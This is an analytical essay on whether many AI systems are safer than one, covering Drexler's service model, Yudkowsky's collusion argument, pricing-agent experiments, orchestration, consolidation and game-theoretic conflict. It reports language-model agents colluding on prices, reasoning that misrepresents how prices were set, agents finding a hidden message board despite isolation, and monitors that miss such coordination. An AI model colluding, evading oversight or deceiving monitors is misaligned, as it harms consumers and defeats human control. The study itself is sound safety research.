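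If people need three or more aligned systems, ten independent systems are less likely to turn out well than one. A shared cause of failure then becomes an advantage, because a method that works for one system works for all of them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a critical mass of aligned systems could be enough, even if it isn't a majority. They also argue that without a critical mass, people might still keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics. If two groups of systems were almost evenly matched, human support could decide which won. But this requires the misaligned systems to be divided, and people to have something to offer that the systems can't easily take.

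The same arithmetic counts against many systems once alignment methods are good. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one of ten is misaligned is 65%. This may not matter if the others can contain it, but it matters a great deal if one misaligned system can do irreparable damage. The best number of systems therefore depends on how reliable alignment is and how much harm one misaligned system can do.

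Conflict between the systems is another danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war between superintelligences could destroy humanity as a "civilian casualty", even if many of them were aligned. In the most favourable version of the example, where failures are independent and one aligned system is enough, ten systems are still safer than one unless the chance of such a war exceeds about 85%. With three developers, the threshold falls to about 63%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for multipolar outcomes tentative and acknowledge that if lasting conflict is likely enough, it could be safer to gamble once on a single system.

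### Systems that check one another

Another reason to want separate systems is that one can check another's work for faults. This idea is central to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), an older proposal for distributed AI. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to the common assumption that superintelligence would be a single agent with its own goals. He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI systems provide services such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient.

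In Drexler's model, no single service needs every skill, because general ability comes from having services that develop new services. When somebody needs a task done that no existing system can do, development systems design, train and test a new one. AI can therefore speed up its own progress without any system rewriting itself, because the development systems are separate from the systems they build.

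Drexler uses translation to show why a very capable service needn't be dangerous. A superintelligent translator might know a great deal about psychology, history and engineering. But if its developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, any computation it uses for something other than translation, such as planning to acquire money or avoid being switched off, is wasted and makes it a worse translator. He concludes that general agents with open-ended goals would offer "no compelling value", since services could do the same work with less risk.

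Developers also have more ways to look for faults in a collection of services than in a single system. They can test a component by itself, limit what it knows and remembers, and reuse it once they trust it. They can ask several systems for competing designs, have others criticise them, and have still others try to break the result. Engineers already do this with people. As Drexler stresses, it works only if the designers, critics and attackers are independent of one another. He believes that diversity among the systems can also prevent collusion, the claim that critics of distributed designs dispute most.

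Drexler did not think his model was safe in itself. The same services could help criminals, make products more addictive or build the general agents he hoped to make unnecessary. Interacting services might together start to behave like an agent that nobody intended. He also expected people to build general agents unless somebody actively prevented it, and he considered agents built to maximize profit an especially hard case. An owner who wants such an agent has a clear reason to prefer one that can pursue any opportunity without asking.

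### General models in specialised roles

The main objection to Drexler's model is that the technology developed differently. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post, criticises it for leaving out foundation models, which developers train once on a broad range of material and then adapt to many tasks. The post's author had the impression from Drexler's report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. The omission was large but understandable, because the report came out at the start of 2019, shortly before GPT-2.

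A critic in the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* wrote that there were three big companies with three big models instead of a modular economy of services. The critic expected no rival factions among copies of the same model, because they had the same memories and much the same values. The post's author replied that the copies of GPT-4 didn't plan or act together, and that general models could still specialise, much as people with general abilities do different jobs.

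Later events partly support both of them. Developers now sell general models as agents for a wide range of tasks, so the prediction of separately trained specialists was mostly wrong. But the agents in OpenAI's hacking test divided their work much as Drexler pictured, even though near-copies filled nearly all the roles.

Drexler has since emphasised roles more than separately trained models. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares a safe arrangement of AI systems to a large human organisation. Several models propose plans, and others criticise them. People choose a plan with AI advice, and specialised systems carry it out, each with a fixed task and budget. Other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. He argues that such a structure can be trustworthy even if no component is, and points out that people have reached the Moon through organisations that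 no single member fully understood.

The organisational part of the model has therefore lasted better than the technical part, but independence between services is no longer automatic. If each service had its own model, trained separately on its own task, a checker would usually have different weaknesses from the system it checked. When both run on the same general model, someone has to create those differences deliberately.

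Some differences between systems are easy to create. A commenter on the 2023 post reported that GPT-4 could recognise rule-breaking in its own output if a new session examined the text without the prompt that had tricked the first one. A copy can therefore be a useful checker if the fault comes from the prompt, but it is much less useful if the fault comes from training, because the copy has the same fault. The commenter recommended using a model from a different developer, and Anderson gave similar advice after the incidents of 2026.

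How well AI systems can check one another depends mainly on how many independently developed models there are. A single company could set up such checks by renting models from its competitors, but a million households could not if all their agents ran on the same model.

### Power that nobody holds alone

A single company or government could run many AI systems with readable messages, contained mistakes and independent checkers, and still use them to rule everyone else. The argument from power is about preventing this, so it requires several principals who can resist one another.

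The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *All Watched Over*, applies the argument to AI systems as well as their owners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised the possibility, with considerable uncertainty, that AI systems aligned with human values would decide how to distribute resources to people. Barak objects that this makes AI a parent that rewards and punishes its children, or in effect a benevolent dictator. He thinks even a very well-behaved model can't replace a democratic process. He wants no one entity to be in charge, and credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents.

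The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination gives one reason to object even to a ruler who treats everyone well. On this view, a slave with a kind master isn't free, because the kindness lasts only as long as the master wishes. People who lived under one overwhelmingly powerful AI system would be in a similar position, whatever its values and whoever built it.

The ruler also might not stay kind. Most people behave fairly well partly because they depend on others, who can refuse to work with them, compete with them or vote them out. Somebody with decisive control over AI would be free of most of those pressures. The position would also attract people who want power for its own sake. Safety would then depend on the ruler's character much more than it does under any ordinary government.

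Finally, a single dominant power could make its values permanent. Many moral views that once seemed obvious to most people, such as the acceptance of slavery, now seem terrible. If one government had fixed its values forever in 1700, later generations could not have corrected them. Several independent powers can try different ways of living and learn from each other's results.

Having several powers doesn't guarantee these safety benefits. Three companies might collude and share control. A single project might license its model to hundreds of firms and still be able to cut any of them off. Power could also be spread across many AI systems while people kept hardly any of it. A distributed design protects people only if they, or institutions that answer to them, control a real share of the systems.

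Barak acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that the technology favours large, central systems. The hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted to free computing from companies such as IBM were helped by cheaper, smaller machines. Today, more capable AI requires more data, computing power and electricity, which few organisations can afford. Barak replies that people and legislators can still choose how much efficiency or safety to trade for freedom. This is true, but his essay explains much better why they should make that choice than how they could make it work.

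He also warns against using danger to justify control. He notes that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and real terrorists when the National Security Agency expanded its surveillance, yet in hindsight the loss of liberty wasn't worth it. The comparison is persuasive for moderate risks. But society could recover from a spy it failed to catch, so the comparison is less persuasive if one misused AI system could kill millions of people.

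### Whether rivals would stay close

People who prefer a distributed world might not get one, because a developer that pulled far enough ahead could disable its rivals, leaving one system instead of many. Millidge considers what this would require and leans weakly towards thinking it won't happen.

How far one developer could pull ahead depends largely on its head start and how quickly its AI systems could improve themselves. If a developer has a three-month lead and its systems double in capability every month, they will be eight times as capable as its rival's when the rival begins to improve at the same rate. If each doubling takes six months, they will be only about 1.4 times as capable. In January 2026, Millidge noted that training a successor model usually took three to six months, and that new chips and power supplies took months or years. He suspected that returns on self-improvement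 would diminish, but called the evidence circumstantial.

The leader would then have to use its better AI to take control before the others caught up. Millidge thinks winning elections or buying up the market would take too long. A cyberattack that destroyed or secretly corrupted rival systems would be much faster, and he suspects a superintelligence would be very good at such attacks. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on rivals having strong security.

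If no AI system wins quickly, the weaker ones can combine against the leader. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, in which players ally against whoever is growing fastest. A leader with 40 units of power can defeat either of two rivals with 30 each, but together the rivals have 60. He expects such coalitions to produce a fairly stable group of a few powerful AI systems. The coalitions work only if the rivals notice the danger in time and trust one another enough to act, which is a problem of horizontal coordination.

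When Millidge wrote the essay, he saw many labs in what looked like a close race. This fits his view but doesn't confirm it, because a developer may have a better model that it hasn't released. He also points out that people who expect a single winner predict a close race at first too, because they think the leader will pull away only once its AI can improve itself quickly.

Two developers with almost equal models would also be much less likely to produce at least one aligned system than ten independent systems would be to include one. If each developer has a 10% chance of producing aligned systems, and all of a developer's systems succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one of the two developers succeeds is 19%. For ten independent systems, each with the same 10% chance, it is 65%.

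## Whether many systems would end up acting as one

Even ten systems from ten developers would give people little protection if the systems worked together against them, or if one owner came to direct all ten. The first case is collusion, in which the systems stay separate but pursue a common plan. The second is consolidation, in which one system, owner or supplier gains control over the rest.

### The dispute over collusion

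Drexler hoped that diverse AI systems could check one another, but many AI safety researchers treated it as settled that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. In 2022 Drexler published an adapted version of the relevant chapter of his 2019 report online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, replied with the same objection.

Yudkowsky imagines twenty systems much smarter than any person, perhaps with opposing jobs such as writing proposals and finding faults in them. If all twenty would do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, he thinks it is arrogant to expect that people could stop them. The systems might not even need to talk, since each could simulate a range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Similar reasoning might lead near-copies to cooperate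 in a prisoner's dilemma, and he extends it to systems with different designs. He thinks people would be left out because they can't model the systems well enough to make the same kind of conditional deal.

Systems wouldn't need similar goals to act together. Suppose two systems each want control of the world's resources, which is worth 1 to the system that gets it and 0 to the other. If they keep exposing each other's plots, people stay in charge and both get 0. If they take over together and toss a coin for control, each gets 0.5 on average. The incentive disappears only if their goals are exact opposites, so that each loses whatever the other gains. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could build such a pair, because current training gives developers too little control over a system's goals. A commenter replied that reversing a goal is mathematically easy, but conceded that this might not be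 useful.

The coin toss also assumes that the loser will accept the result, or that neither system expects the other to overpower it first. And it assumes that people can't credibly promise either system a reward worth more than 0.5 to it for revealing the plot, because a system with that offer would do better to accept.

Drexler's reply rests on the logic of the claim. The objection says that *all* groups of highly capable systems would collude, so he needs only *some* workable arrangement in which they would not. Examples of groups that would collude don't refute him. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. The last column of the table applies them to copies of one model:

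| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Small numbers of actors | Large numbers of actors | There may be thousands, but they tend to decide alike |
| Insensitivity to defectors (partial collusion is enough) | Sensitivity to defectors (collusion fails unless it is complete) | Depends on the task, but copies are less likely to defect one at a time |
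| Similarity among actors | Diversity among actors | Similar by construction |
| Free communication | Constrained communication | Designers can limit it, unless the copies find another channel |
| Repeated decisions with observable actions | Single decisions with limited observability | Depends on whether they answer one question or work for days |
| Common knowledge of all this | Lack of shared knowledge about the strategic situation | The same training gives them the same background knowledge |

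Copies therefore already have the similarity and much of the shared knowledge needed to collude, and having many of them helps people less than it seems to. Designers can still control how copies communicate, how often they interact and how many must take part for a plot to work.

Drexler argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions in the middle column. They get better answers by asking several different systems for proposals and others for criticism. They get more stable results by giving a fixed model one problem at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. He accepts that designers must sometimes treat many copies as a single source of information. But designers could run copies without a shared clock, which would make it hard for them to time a joint action. They could also rerun a copy from a saved state with different questions to see whether its account changes.

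Whether AI systems could keep a plot secret depends heavily on how many take part and how independent they are. Suppose a plot fails if even one participant reports it, and each has a 20% chance of doing so. If those chances are independent, a plot between two systems goes unreported 64% of the time, and a plot among twenty about 1% of the time. If the twenty are copies that either all report it or all stay silent, it goes unreported 80% of the time. Yudkowsky would reject the 20% figure, because he expects every sufficiently capable system to see that staying silent is in its interest.

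One participant in the wider discussion found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups, but agreed with Yudkowsky about unconstrained pairs. An example of such a pair is found in AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. He thought the probability of collusion in such a pair would approach 1 as the systems became more capable.

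He also suggested giving AI systems roles in which collusion can do little harm. For instance, an AI system could suggest where a conventional program should look for a solution, while the program checks every candidate itself. Bad advice would then waste time but could not get a wrong answer accepted. This is a strong safeguard for problems whose answers a program can check, such as making a schedule that meets a set of constraints, but it doesn't help with judging whether a new law is fair.

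Yudkowsky accepts that designers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asks how those systems could protect the world from stronger ones that someone else builds six months later. Drexler would use them to plan, test and build defences before the stronger systems arrive, while defenders still have far more resources. Yudkowsky also objects that systems built to catch one another's lies have to think about minds and deception, which he would want a dangerous system to avoid. He would rather have one system that works on a single engineering problem and sets off an alarm if it starts thinking about minds.

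Drexler is right on the narrow point, since nobody has shown that every possible group of systems would collude. But his example is a set of systems that answer separate questions, and developers now also sell agents that remember, use the internet and work for days. Limits on communication have been hard to maintain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a hidden message board even though OpenAI meant to isolate them. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) reports that another group of agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, cooperated in ways their developers did not intend. Neither case is a fair test of Drexler's proposal, because these groups lacked most of the diversity and opposing roles that he asks for.

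### High prices without an agreement

Markets allow a more exact test of whether separate systems collude. Economists can calculate the price that competing sellers would charge in a simple simulated market and compare it with the price the systems charge.

The best-known early test is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and reward. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of how much each price is worth in each situation, counting later profits as well as immediate ones. After each round it updates one entry:

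new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, and a price with an estimated value of 100 earns a profit of 12 and leads to a situation whose best option is also worth 100. The new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (12 + 0.95 × 100), or 100.7. The algorithm usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

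Two such algorithms set prices simultaneously in repeated rounds. They could not communicate, nobody had told them to collude, and they started with no information about the market. They typically ended up charging somewhat less than a monopolist would but much more than the competitive price. Each also learned to punish the other's price cuts by cutting its own price for a while, after which both gradually returned to the high price.

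This is collusion in the economist's sense because it involves punishment. High prices alone can result from bad learning. In an earlier study, algorithms with no memory, which could not punish anyone, held back output even more than those with memory. A seller that charges too much by mistake will lose out to a better algorithm, whereas a seller in a punishment scheme has no reason to change. Competition law has trouble with such schemes because it usually targets explicit agreements, and these algorithms never made one.

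Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew but remained substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the sellers' costs or demand differed. The main reason for doubt was that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, although prices began to rise much earlier.

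Language models don't need the long training that Q-learning does, because they can follow instructions in ordinary language and start with some knowledge of markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Fish and colleagues, which found that language models colluded without that training, even when the researchers varied the wording of the prompts.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, then asked whether this depends on the sellers being alike. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. The researchers told some to maximise profit over a long period and others to care only about the short term, and they hid rivals' past prices from some agents. The figures show how far prices rose above the competitive level:

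| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted language models | about 0% |
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| Two patient models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient language model and one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
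| Five patient language models | 3% |

One impatient seller can be enough to prevent collusion. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 a round while both keep prices high, 14 in the round when it undercuts the other, and 6 a round once they compete. If δ is the weight a seller gives to next round's earnings relative to this round's, keeping prices high is worth 10/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ), so collusion pays only if δ is at least 0.5. If one seller has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.3, the second will undercut. Hiding data discourages collusion in another way, because a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut.

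These results support Drexler on several points. Diverse aims, unequal information, very different algorithms and the addition of a fifth seller all reduced collusion. But three sellers charged more than two did, and using models of different sizes barely reduced collusion, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. A regulator that only counted the different models in a market could easily miss this kind of collusion.

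The five sellers did not collude during the experiment, but they might with more time or better models. Anthropic's pricing agents, in groups of three to eight, matched one another's prices even without a private channel.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude helps. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, the agents responded to a prompt telling them to avoid collusion. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, a written ban made no reliable difference.

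Reading the agents' reasoning doesn't reliably expose collusion either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine language models' written reasoning with what drove their prices in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model openly stated its cooperative intent, but its written reasoning misrepresented how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning matched its behaviour most closely still kept prices above the competitive level. A monitor that looks for a suspicious plan could therefore pass an honest account of ordinary business reasoning even though buyers are paying too much.

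Businesses with different roles can also end up working together. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which shopping platforms and the sellers on them independently learned complementary strategies that exploited biases in customers' AI shopping agents and left the customers worse off. Both gained from the same weakness in those agents, even though their different roles and information would normally count as diversity.

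It is unclear how far these experiments apply to superintelligent systems. Markets have several of the features on Drexler's list that favour collusion, especially repeated decisions that everyone can see, so the results don't show that well-separated systems would collude. But collusion in the experiments needed neither great intelligence nor any plan to deceive, so it could appear well before the systems that Yudkowsky worries about.

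### General ability from many narrow agents

Systems can also come to act as one because they are useful to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls the result a patchwork AGI, a group of agents with complementary skills that together can do everything a general intelligence could. The four agents that divided up the investor's report would be a small example if none of them could have written it alone. A network with enough different skills could do almost any task this way.

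Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect this. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough and adapt them to particular tasks. Shared communication standards then let agents find and hire one another. If connecting agents stays difficult, the network will stay sparse. If it becomes almost effortless, general ability could emerge quickly, perhaps when somebody introduces an orchestrator that is better at choosing which agent to use for each task. It might also emerge without an orchestrator, if agents borrow or buy one another's skills. People could be part of the patchwork too, doing narrow jobs such as physical work while the agents set the goals.

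Such a group would resemble a corporation, which can carry out plans that no employee could manage alone and have aims that no employee personally shares. Checking each agent separately would not reveal the group's aims. A network designed to be distributed could therefore become a single powerful actor without anyone deciding to build one.

One premise of the hypothesis is now weaker. In December 2025 the researchers wrote that no single model or agent had come close to having all the abilities of a general intelligence, and that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person longer than three hours. By late 2026 single models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announces an API that lets outside developers run agents for days at a time. Models still have uneven skills, but one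 general model can now fill most of the roles that a patchwork would need specialists for.

This makes it less likely that general ability will *first* appear in a network of narrow agents. The argument about cost still holds, because a business has no reason to pay for the best model to sort its post. The safety concern also remains, but it now applies to a large group made up mostly of copies of one general model. In a patchwork of unlike agents, the differences between them might at least lead a member to object. Tomašev and colleagues mention that a group of copies would have less misalignment among its members and count this as an advantage for coordination, but it is a disadvantage for people hoping that the members will check one another.

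Adding agents may also bring less new ability than the hypothesis suggests. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that more agents let a group solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. Naam also points out that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. He acknowledges that there is little experimental data and that better ways of dividing up hard problems could change his conclusion. Even if he is right, a group that gains only speed could outpace its human overseers.

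### Ten thousand agents with one principal

In September 2026, OpenAI provided the clearest example so far of a very large group of AI agents acting under one direction. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the agents resolved a famous question about the equations of fluid motion by proving that a fluid that starts out smooth can, under a smooth outside force, reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

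The effort began on September 1, after staff heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of major open questions in mathematics. OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open problems on the list and several others. All the agents ran on one unreleased model. For the fluid problem, staff asked some groups to prove that solutions stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Agents could communicate only within their own group.

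After nearly 100 agents solved an easier, related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to this one and gave them the new result. Partway through, it replaced the model with a further-trained version. Staff also had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collect the most useful ideas from each group, and used them to guide the other groups. The group that found the proof had received this guidance and contained about 10,000 agents at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then spent 17 hours converting the proof into a form a computer could check.

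Work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages, or about 30,000 an hour. At five seconds each, one person would need 3,750 hours to read them. Staff directed the agents without following most of what they said, because a few decisions were enough: which problems to attempt, where to move agents, when to change the model and which ideas to spread. As in the earlier example of the retailer's thousand agents, but on a larger scale, the work was highly distributed while one company kept all the power over it.

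The run doesn't settle Naam's argument. OpenAI credits a large improvement in the model as well as the system of agents, and it didn't report what one agent or a hundred could have done on the same problem. The run does show that one organisation can buy a lot of coordinated work quite cheaply. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the output for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The fluid problem's share of that is about $6.5 million. Many companies and governments could afford to spend that much, but only OpenAI had the model.

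OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* says that in October the company and two partners described a similar effort, in which thousands of agents searched data from millions of brain cells.

### The pull towards the centre

Separate owners might also hand over control unintentionally, because central direction often works better. A thousand agents need only 1,000 connections to an orchestrator, compared with nearly half a million if they all deal with one another. Human organisations need layers of middle managers because no manager can talk to a thousand people at once, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI orchestrator could deal with every agent directly.

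Central direction has also helped in practice. The coding company Cursor used custom software to direct hundreds of agents building a web browser and keep them from descending into chaos (Fortune, 2026). Paliskara and colleagues found that teams of agents shared a computing budget much better once they had a lead agent. An orchestrator gains power even without formal authority, because it decides which agents get work, sees all the results and can stop calling on an agent that disagrees with it.

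Households would tend to choose the orchestrator that can reach the most agents, and agents would tend to work with the one that has the most customers. One orchestrator could therefore end up with most of the market, as often happens with online platforms. This is not inevitable, since households can use several orchestrators if switching between them is easy.

Shared models also concentrate control in their developers. In its mathematics run, OpenAI changed all its agents at once by giving them a newer model. A developer whose model runs a million households' agents could similarly change how they all negotiate or what they recommend, perhaps without the households noticing. Each household would still be its agent's principal in name, but its real control would depend on whether it could detect and refuse such a change.

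Shared infrastructure can also give one company control. With the Agents API, OpenAI lets outside developers build agents on the same system that runs its own. OpenAI manages the system, which handles each agent's context and tools and coordinates any agents working under it. This saves developers a lot of difficult work, but if most of them used one such service, its operator could see or interrupt a large share of all agents, including those of its competitors' customers. The central directory of an agent market poses the same risk, but a hosting service can become central without any public decision to create it.

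These kinds of consolidation can also reinforce one another, because a company that supplies the leading model is well placed to supply the hosting and the orchestrator too. All of this can happen without misaligned AI systems or a company with bad intentions.

### What the proposed remedies would miss

As one remedy, Tomašev and colleagues want software to map which agents deal with each other and look for groups that settle into stable, heavy communication, which they call "intelligence cores". A sudden jump in what such a group can do would be especially worrying if the group was also gathering resources. The same map could reveal prices that move together among supposedly independent sellers.

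Such a map shows only the traffic that the operator can see. The agents on OpenAI's hidden message board would not have appeared on a map of approved channels. Sellers that coordinate by reading public prices send one another no messages, and copies can make the same choice without contact. The software would also flag many harmless groups, such as a retailer's agents, which have good reason to work closely together. Agents also change more easily than people. They can delete themselves, make copies or act through others, so a stable group may look like a series of short-lived ones.

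Requiring diversity addresses the problem of copies more directly. Keppo and colleagues suggest policies that encourage sellers to use different algorithms, and think that authorities reviewing a merger should ask whether it would make the firms' pricing objectives more alike. They also think their results on unequal data support limits on data-sharing. The US Justice Department made data-sharing central to its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

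But a diversity rule has to say which differences count. Two sizes of one model are different products, but in the pricing experiment they colluded almost as much as two identical models. Models from different developers may also have learned from much the same text, or one may have learned from the other's output. The platforms and sellers that exploited shopping agents would have passed most tests of diversity. A diversity rule would also have no effect on consolidation if one company owned all the systems or they all depended on one host.

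Diversity also has drawbacks. Agents trained on different traffic rules failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in most of Hammond and colleagues' test scenes. A power grid might be safer with several kinds of agents that won't all fail together, but only if they can still understand one another in an emergency.

The remaining proposal is to limit concentrated power itself. Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any agent, orchestrator, owner or group from gathering an outsized share of a market's computing power. The market could tax or ration computing power, and inspect participants that seem to be seeking power. These measures would slow a group trying to outgrow everyone else and give overseers time to investigate.

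A cap on computing power works only if those enforcing it know who is acting together. Under a cap of 5% per owner, ten owners with 4% each would all comply, but if their agents colluded, they would together control 40%. A cap also does little to limit influence that comes from other sources. A directory or an orchestrator, for example, may determine which agents get work while using very few computers of its own.

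An owner may choose to pay a tax and go ahead anyway. OpenAI's mathematics run cost an estimated $6.5 million, so a 50% tax would have added $3.25 million, which is unlikely to stop a company that wants to be first. A much higher tax might stop such a company, but it would also stop hospitals or universities from using thousands of agents for useful research.

The largest gap is that the caps and taxes apply only inside the market. OpenAI's run used the company's own systems and a model that was unavailable to anyone else, so a market operator could not have measured the run, let alone limited it. Only a government, or several acting together, could limit what developers do privately.

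## Rivalry among many systems and the case for centralising

AI systems that never collude or merge can still be dangerous, because they may race, threaten and fight one another. People could suffer as bystanders, or gradually lose control to competing systems because anyone who slowed theirs down would fall behind. Some critics of distributed designs therefore want a single actor in charge.

### Seven conditions that make failures likelier

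Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail. One is network effects, through which small errors spread. When they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, its accuracy on factual questions about the articles fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Another is multi-agent security, which covers attacks that exploit the links between agents. In one study, a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. A third is emergent agency, in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has, as in a patchwork AGI. The other four bear more directly on rivalry. They are information asymmetries, commitment and trust problems, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics.

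Information asymmetries can prevent a deal even when both sides would gain from it. Suppose a buyer's agent values some data at 10, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 8. An offer of 8 always succeeds and earns the buyer 2. An offer of 2 succeeds only half the time but earns 8 when it does, an average of 4. The buyer therefore offers 2, and half the time a mutually profitable deal falls through. The seller can't solve this by announcing a cost of 8, because a seller with a cost of 2 would say the same. More intelligent agents would still have an incentive to bluff, and they may bluff better. In one experiment, a trading agent rewarded for profit learned to mislead other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark.

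Problems of commitment and trust include the lost deals and threats described earlier, but agents may also bind themselves to a mistake. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a threat is more believable if nobody can call it off, but that also makes a false alarm very dangerous. A human override may not help much. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but decided that it was probably right.

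Developers and users keep the agents that do well, and this selection can favour harmful behaviour when success means beating others, as in the ranked tournaments described earlier. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models played a repeated social dilemma and passed successful strategies on to later generations. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. These models are long out of date, but the differences suggest that competition doesn't push all agents in the same direction.

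Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep reacting to one another. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. If one program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 30% more than the first, each round raises both prices by about 29%. A $50 book then passes $1 million after 40 rounds. Anyone who looked at the price would notice the mistake, but by the time of the 2010 Flash Crash, competition had already pushed trading programs to act much faster than their supervisors could.

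All four factors also affect people and companies, so they are not reasons to expect AI agents to be worse than humans. AI mainly changes the speed and scale. Hammond and colleagues also say they leave out almost all the benefits of having many agents, so their list can't show that a single system would be safer.

### Why rational parties fight

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses research on war to explain why two rational parties may fail to reach a settlement, even though fighting is wasteful and there should be a settlement that both prefer.

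Suppose powers A and B dispute a resource worth 100 to each. A would win a fight 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 60 - 20 = 40 from fighting and B 40 - 20 = 20, so any division that gives A between 40 and 80 is better for both. If they can't divide the resource, they can avoid losing 20 each by drawing lots with the same 60:40 odds, perhaps by running a simulation of the war that both trust. This leaves two main explanations for why rational parties would fight.

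The first is private information. If A and B each have a secret weapon, each may reasonably put its own chance of winning at 75%. Each then expects 75 - 20 = 55 from fighting and won't settle for less, but there is only 100 to divide. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. If each side's losses from fighting were 30 instead of 20, each would accept 45, and a deal would be possible. Clifton cites a more general result that, in one standard model, a peaceful settlement exists only if the losses from war are large enough. Attacks that involve little loss for the attacker, as some cyberattacks might, could therefore make settlements harder to reach.

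The second explanation is that the parties can't commit to a settlement. Suppose there are no secret weapons, but A is growing stronger and will have a 90% chance of winning next year. B can expect 20 from fighting now. Next year it would expect 10 - 20 = -10, so A could demand nearly everything and B would have to agree. A may sincerely promise to leave B a share of 30, but B has little reason to believe the promise and may attack while it still can. Some historians think that Germany's fear of a rising Russia contributed to the First World War in this way. A developer whose AI systems are improving much faster than everyone else's would put its rivals in B's position.

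Clifton also gives a simple model of threats. The first number in each cell is the target's payoff:

| | Threatener makes a threat | Threatener makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target would give in | -5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target would refuse | -10, -2 | 0, 0 |

If the target refuses, a threatener that carries out its threat loses 2 and gains nothing. A target that expects the threatener to see this can safely refuse. But if the threatener has visibly bound itself to carry out the threat, the target does better to give in. The target can protect itself by binding itself to refuse, provided it does so first and the threatener knows. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, as in the game of Chicken. If both commit at once, the threat is carried out, and the target ends up with -10 and the threatener with -2.

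One way out is for an agent to commit to carrying out a threat only if the other side rejects a particular division that is better for both than the gamble. This works if the two sides have similar ideas of a fair division, and can fail badly if they don't. Clifton also discusses surrogate goals, in which a likely target adopts an extra goal whose loss would do little harm. For example, an agent that guards hospital records might also treat the deletion of a worthless file as a serious loss. If the file is slightly easier to threaten, a rational blackmailer will threaten it instead of the records, and the patients are safe even if negotiations fail. For this to work, the blackmailer has to believe that the agent will act as if the file matters, and the arrangement must not attract many more threats.

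Clifton concludes that, at first sight, a single dominant actor would be better for avoiding conflict, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". The qualification matters because the struggle for dominance could itself be the worst conflict.

### Whether the first system could eliminate the rest

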